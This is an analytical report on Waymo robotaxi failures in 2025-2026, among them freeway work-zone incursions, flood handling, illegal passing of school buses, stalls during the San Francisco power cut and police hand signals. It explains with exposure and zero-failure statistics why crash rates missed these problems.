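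Installation began on 16 June and reached every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. It told Quartz (2026) that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries that Waymo listed | Where | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix | Reviewed it with the events of 19 April |
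| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of planned closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Bay Area | Stopped freeway service and recalled the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Freeways | Changed the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Freeway lanes marked with cones | Withdrew from freeways and filed a second recall |

The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, presumably because the cars share much of their software. A quiet month is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if each car made its mistakes independently.

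### November 2026

The last two rows of the table come from the second recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo's change on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

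The DMV acted over two incidents. In one, three Waymos entered the construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back all the traffic behind it. According to Rivers, the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

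Potter puts the Burlingame closure on 5 November and the traffic break on 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places both in the previous week. That fits the filing, which dates the three cars to 9 November. Unless two groups of three cars entered closures within a week, 9 November is probably the right date for the Burlingame closure. In that case, the cars that prompted the order entered the closure after Waymo's latest software change. Either way, the filing lists three entries after that change.

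The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. He noted that the new incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

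KQED describes the order as a ban on operating and testing. But Potter reports that the DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit, and Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and another over police hand signals. Press reports disagreed about the size of the closed-lane recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes one report of 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is from the June recall. Rivers gives 4,488, from the new recall documents, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. Unlike the June recall, the new one includes cars with the sixth-generation system.

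Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. On 30 November, Rivers found that the only fix in place was still to keep the cars off freeways.

The June remedy may have worked for the closures it was designed for. The spring defect involved construction zones that the software missed or ranked too low, while the autumn filing covers more general failures to recognize and avoid closed lanes. Freeway closures vary in their signs, cones, vehicles and police, so a fix for one arrangement may not work for another. Even so, the June filing gave forecasters a much better warning than any crash rate, because it identified the kind of place where the cars would fail again.

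### Why crash rates missed the closures

Waymo's published comparison did not capture the problem, because it covers only surface streets and because even a freeway comparison would not have counted cars that hit nothing.

Waymo's published mileage probably contains no freeway driving. Multiplying each of the five cities' benchmark crash rates by that city's mileage gives a total of about 1,024 expected injury crashes, the same total that Waymo's comparison implies. The comparison therefore uses all 271.3 million miles, and Waymo limits it to surface streets. If the total did include some freeway miles, the comparison would match them with a human crash rate for surface streets. Either way, it doesn't provide the freeway mileage needed to turn the 11 entries into a rate.

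People also drive into work zones, but there is no human rate for comparison because the police records used for the benchmarks include only those who crash.

California's new reporting rules would probably have captured this incident only if an officer had issued a notice of a traffic violation. Slade said the car "blasted through cones", so it may have struck some. The federal order can cover contact with an object, but hitting a cone would not add to a count of injuries.

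Waymo replied to the order that these were "largely isolated incidents" without collisions or injuries. In earlier disputes, the company has also cited a record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is good, but it comes from other roads, and a fleet that is very safe at city intersections can still be dangerous to people resurfacing a freeway.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each entry has a probability *q* of ending in a collision, the chance that all 11 entries end without one is (1 − *q*)¹¹, which falls to 5% when *q* is 24%. The autumn record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with almost one collision for every four entries. This upper limit is even higher if cars that entered on the same day faced much the same risk.

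A single fatal crash would not have changed the average much either. If a car had killed a worker during one entry and Waymo had added that crash to its comparison through June, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, against 58 expected at the human rate, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

The word "isolated" could still be fair if the cars had handled thousands of closures correctly. Waymo drives an unusually large share of its miles overnight, when road crews do much of their freeway work, so its cars may encounter closures more often than most drivers do. Failures are best measured per closure encountered, but the recall reports do not give the number of closures.

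The same number would help the DMV decide when to lift the order. Waymo has to demonstrate that its system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the zero-failure bound, its cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering one to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Supervised testing could supply some of that evidence if Waymo counted each time the specialist took over to keep the car out. California requires the company to report such a takeover only if it responded to a system failure, and doesn't require a count of the closures the car passed without help.

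### Flooded roads

A single flooding incident led to a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. Quartz places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected the water and identified it as potentially impassable, but slowed down and kept driving.

Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, where a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The sensors therefore worked, and the fault was in the software that controls the car's response. Driving into the water can make a car lose control, but an empty car that does so won't add an injury to the record unless it hurts someone outside.

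Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which at that point were all the cars Waymo could run without a driver.

On the day of the event, Waymo reduced the range of conditions in which its system was approved to operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a greater risk of flooding. This interim remedy did not make the cars stop for floodwater. In a letter that May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

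About a month after the interim remedy, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooded roads, Hawkins reported. The pause suggests that the company doubted that the first restrictions were enough in those cities. It also makes the remedy hard to evaluate. If no Waymo enters a flood afterward, that would not show that the software makes better decisions when it sees a flooded lane, because the restrictions may have kept the cars away from water, the company may have parked them, or it may not have rained.

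The DMV's approval for Waymo to drive in all rain doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how many miles the cars have driven in heavy rain or how often the company parks them instead.

### Exposure by condition

The amount of driving in which a particular failure could have occurred is called exposure. A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over all the conditions it meets:

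*F* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … ,

where *p* is the share of miles driven in a condition and *f* is the crash rate there. When *p* is tiny, *f* can be very high without raising *F* much. If the cars crash 100 times as often on flooded roads as elsewhere, but drive only one mile in 10,000 on them, floods increase the overall crash rate by about 1%.

The zero-failure bound is the limit on *f* that follows from a clean record. The table shows this bound for a fleet that has driven 271.3 million miles in total and has had no serious crash in the condition being considered.

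| Share of miles in the condition | Miles in the condition | 95% upper limit on serious crashes per million miles there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 million | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 271,300 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,130 | 110 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,713 | 1,100 |
| None | 0 | No limit |

The human benchmark for serious crashes in Waymo's cities averages about 0.2 per million miles. Even for a condition that makes up 1% of Waymo's total miles, the record therefore can't rule out a serious-crash rate five times this benchmark. Freeway closures are a small part of freeway driving, which was only part of Waymo's driving, so their share of the total could easily fall in the table's lower rows.

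Taking cars off the road in bad weather sets *p* to zero for that weather. This is usually the safe choice, but *f* then stays unknown however many miles the fleet adds on dry days. The company also tends to withdraw its cars just after a failure has shown where evidence is needed. Waymo's freeway service had this problem twice in 2026. The cars stopped using freeways in May, returned with revised software on 25 June, and used it for less than five months before the DMV's order.

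Withdrawing robotaxis in bad weather also makes the comparison with human drivers somewhat unfair, because people keep driving in it and the benchmark includes their crashes. The effect is probably small in Waymo's current cities. If 2% of human driving takes place in weather that keeps robotaxis parked, and people crash three times as often in that weather, the benchmark is 4% higher than the human crash rate in the remaining weather. Correcting for this would lower Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 81%. A city with long winters could need a much bigger correction.

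### Snow and ice

Snow is in the table's last row because Waymo's published comparison covers no snowy cities. Forecasts for colder places don't fill the gap. The insurance model's forecast for Boston, for example, draws mainly on data from San Francisco. Waymo's cars get no experience of packed snow there, though the data may be a sensible basis for forecasting a dry June day in Boston.

Snow and ice reduce tyre grip, so cars need more room to stop and must turn more slowly. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of at least *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. *μ* is typically about 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice, so the minimum stopping distance from 25 mph is about 9 metres on dry asphalt, 32 on packed snow and 64 on ice. Following distances and turning speeds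 that are safe in Phoenix could cause crashes in a snowy city, even if the software recognizes everything around the car.

Low friction would also keep test cars below California's hard-braking threshold of 5 metres per second squared. On packed snow with a friction coefficient (*μ*) of 0.2, a car can't brake at more than about 2 metres per second squared, so even its hardest stop would not appear in the reports.

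Measuring a winter crash rate takes time even in a city where it snows every year. Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars averaged about 1,000 miles each per week in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 200 cars in a city with 20 snowy days a year would drive about 576,000 miles on those days. The human benchmark for snow is hard to establish because the human mileage data aren't divided by weather. If it were the same as Waymo's current average of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash, which would take nearly a winter and a half, before the upper limit on its crash rate fell below the benchmark. If the company suspended service on half of the snowy days, probably the worst ones, it would need almost three winters.

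## School buses, power cuts and police directions: failures outside the crash counts

Waymo's cars had trouble with floods and freeway closures, which they had rarely encountered. They also failed on ordinary city streets, where the fleet had driven many millions of miles with few injury crashes. They drove past stopped school buses, blocked junctions during a power cut and moved off after a police officer had signalled them to stop. Waymo has linked only the police case to a collision.

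### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) treats that mileage as a reason for concern, because a fleet that drives so much had probably done the same thing before.

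The school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a Waymo, but the district's police checked the footage after the Atlanta case. They found 19 violations by Waymos since the school year began in August, and by January the count was about two dozen. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

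The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, although Waymo has driven about three times as far in Los Angeles as in Austin. This is weak evidence that the cars behaved better there, because Austin would have had none either if it had relied on its bus drivers to document them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September 2025 it widely deployed software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

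The rule about priority vehicles predated the release but had not caused this behaviour before. If Waymo's account is complete, the fault did not exist during the 100 million miles driven by July, so it could not have shown up in that mileage. NHTSA suspected there had been earlier incidents, and any violation from the first weeks of the Austin school year would probably need a different explanation.

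Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and filed a software recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to the fault.

### Violations after the software change

Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since the last citation that Waymo attributes to the fault dates from 14 November.

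That can't explain the violation on 1 December. By then Waymo had updated every car, and the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. It also lent the company seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test in early December. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official saying two or three more violations followed the test.

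NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the best account of a later case. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car's system then queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

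School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the NTSB had published only preliminary information and had not yet determined the probable cause. But the agent's answer was plainly wrong, and this failure differed from the one in the recall. In the autumn, cars had yielded to buses and then decided to get out of the way. In January, the car waited, could not interpret the signals with confidence, and acted on the agent's answer, which the November fix would not have corrected.

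On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents came after the update. The query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

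Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, about as long as it took to record the earlier two dozen violations. NHTSA lists eight citations from the district. If eight citations were normal for that much school time and the violations were independent, the chance of receiving none would be about one in 3,000. So the cars probably improved, provided the cameras kept running and Waymo kept driving near the buses.

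### Violations per mile and per encounter

Waymo's 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly 14.6 million miles, or 0.8 citations per million miles, which seems low and is close to the fleet's rate of injury crashes. But the cars drove most of those miles with no stopped school bus nearby, so the rate doesn't measure how often they fail when they meet one, which is what a parent would want to know.

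Nobody has published the number of encounters. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| If a car meets a stopped school bus once every | Encounters in 14.6 million miles | Share of encounters that led to a citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 14,600 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 miles | 1,460 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 miles | 146 | 8% |

The rate per mile is the same in every row. It also changes for reasons unrelated to how the cars drive. It falls to almost zero in July, when schools are closed, and it falls if Waymo adds more trips at night. The rate per encounter would change only if the software, the remote staff or the type of encounter changed. All the percentages in the table are probably too low, because many violations never lead to a citation.

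Waymo could use its own logs to calculate how often its cars actually pass school buses illegally. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall, and the company claims that its cars do better, so it presumably has some estimate for them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions.

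A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. It sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these requests early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

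A modest overload is enough to cause long delays. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and a power cut raises demand from five a minute to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After 40 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 20 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has for each car. The waiting cars also hold up others, which may then need help too.

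Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, which is closest to Waymo's explanation. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may then respond to a blocked car before helping the one in front of it.

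Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A car that stopped at three junctions would count three times. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

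If all the long stoppages happened at dark signals, these figures imply roughly one for every four or five signals the cars crossed. Some probably happened in the traffic jams that followed, which would make the rate at the signals lower. The same 1,600 stoppages come to only 13 per million miles when spread over the 127 million miles the fleet had driven by that September.

The city had warnings before December, though crash rates could not have provided them. Cruise cars had stopped together in North Beach in August 2023. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the CPUC asked both companies that month how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly. Smith and a colleague had also called for emergency plans that allowed for the possibility of remote staff being overwhelmed.

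Waymo paused its service during the power cut and then changed its software. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the company could now send word of a regional power cut to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals would not need to contact remote assistance. Waymo also introduced a system for prioritizing problems and gave more training to the staff who answer its emergency hotline. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

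The change removes the cause of the queue, but it also removes a safety check that Waymo once thought necessary. If a car misjudges a dark junction, no person will be there to stop it. But the school bus case in January shows that asking a person can make things worse. Only another power cut of similar size would show whether the new arrangement works.

The California DMV's April 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's electronic order. In one case during the power cut, before these rules existed, Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

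Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, and several crashes seem to have followed, so a crash count could include part of that failure. It would not include the San Francisco stoppages, or the ambulance delay even if the patient had died because of it.

### Officers directing traffic by hand

Waymo filed its second recall of 19 November 2026 because its cars might not obey a person directing traffic. A car that had stopped for an officer's hand signals might not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission, according to the summary of NHTSA's notice in Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The recall covers 4,488 cars that had software older than a 17 September update.

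The incident followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly came between the car and the officer. A human driver would assume that an order to stop still applied while a van passed in between, but the car evidently did not retain the instruction this way.

Mack Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that such situations are hard because driving is partly social. An officer can overrule a red light, but a passer-by waving from the kerb may have no authority. An officer could also wave a car towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use. No list of traffic laws covers every case, so he expects companies to work through these cases one recall at a time.

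Waymo completed the remedy on 6 November, less than two weeks before it filed the recall, so there has been little time to see whether it keeps working. The car that tried to pass Highway Patrol officers that month doesn't show that the remedy failed, because responding to a rolling roadblock on a freeway is a different task from waiting at a junction.

The failure involving police directions is the only one of these that could have shown up in a crash count, where it would have appeared as one collision at a junction. An analyst would learn that an officer had been directing traffic only by reading the crash report, and only if the company had mentioned it there.

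San Francisco objected to this gap in the records after the CPUC approved Waymo's paid driverless service in August 2023. It applied for a rehearing, partly because the decision did not require Waymo to report what the city called "street interference incidents". California's new reports on immobilizations and police notices of violations now cover some of these incidents, but not those in Austin or Atlanta.

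### A thousand cars and one fault

Crash rates also mislead because the cars in a fleet share software, maps and remote staff, so many can fail at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per day of stopping in the road until somebody fetches it. The city then averages one stoppage a day. If the cars fail independently, most days have at most two stoppages. But the average is the same if a shared fault stops all 1,000 cars on one day in 1,000 and no car stops on any other day.

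| | Independent stoppages | Simultaneous stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of none in a whole year | Practically zero | 69% |
| Cars to fetch on the worst day | A handful | 1,000 |

One or two tow trucks could handle the independent stoppages for thousands of years, but simultaneous stoppages would block the city about once every three years.

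A clean record is also much weaker evidence when one fault can stop every car at once. A fleet of 1,000 cars with a 0.1% daily chance of such a stoppage might go a year without one. An analyst who treated each of the 365,000 car-days as a separate trial would use the zero-failure bound to put the upper limit at 3/365,000, or about eight stoppages per million car-days. The true rate is 1,000 per million, over 120 times as high. Because the fault stops all the cars together, the fleet has had only 365 trials, one for each day. The correct bound is therefore 3/365, or 0.8% a day, which is well above the true chance of 0.1%.

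Real fleets are somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. On any one day, *N* cars provide about as much evidence as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 1,000 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 91 cars.

Waymo's cars also shared the school bus fault, but they encountered buses on different days and in different cities. The violations therefore came one at a time, and Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks. A company gets no such warning in a power cut, because hundreds of cars encounter the problem in the same hour and send requests for help to the same staff. A power cut can also expose several weaknesses at once, since police officers often direct traffic by hand where the signals have failed.

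### Human drivers, quick fixes and injuries prevented

School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus violations the Austin district recorded in the 2025–26 school year. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

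The raw totals don't show whether Waymo's cars did better than human drivers, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. If the district had recorded a hypothetical 5,000 violations, Waymo's two dozen would be about 0.5% of them. Its cars would then have done better only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Their share may have been that high, but Waymo hasn't published the numbers to show it.

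One person illegally passing a school bus is little evidence of how the next driver will behave. In Westchester County, New York, repeat offenders account for fewer than 5% of citations, according to School Bus Fleet. But if a Waymo illegally passes a bus because of a software fault, every car with the same software may do it too.

This also makes the fault easier to fix. Waymo updated all its affected cars in 12 days, faster than any police force could retrain every driver in Austin. The remedy for police signals took about seven weeks from the September update to completion. But the school bus fault was also introduced by a software update, and violations continued after the fix. Quick updates limit how long a known fault lasts, but they don't ensure that the company has found every cause.

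The best argument for the fleet is that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At human drivers' crash rates, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 840 more injury crashes than they did, including 55 more with a serious injury or death. Nobody has reported an injury from the school bus violations. If one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, which seems high, two dozen passes would cause an average of 0.24 collisions. A city choosing between this fleet and the same miles driven by people would be right to give the crash record more weight.

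The balance could change as fleets grow. The number of injuries prevented rises roughly in proportion to miles driven, but the harm from many cars stopping at once can rise faster, because streets and tow trucks are limited. In October, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its current fleet. If its San Francisco fleet grew by the same factor and nothing else changed, people would have to move more than 300 cars by hand in a power cut like the one in December.
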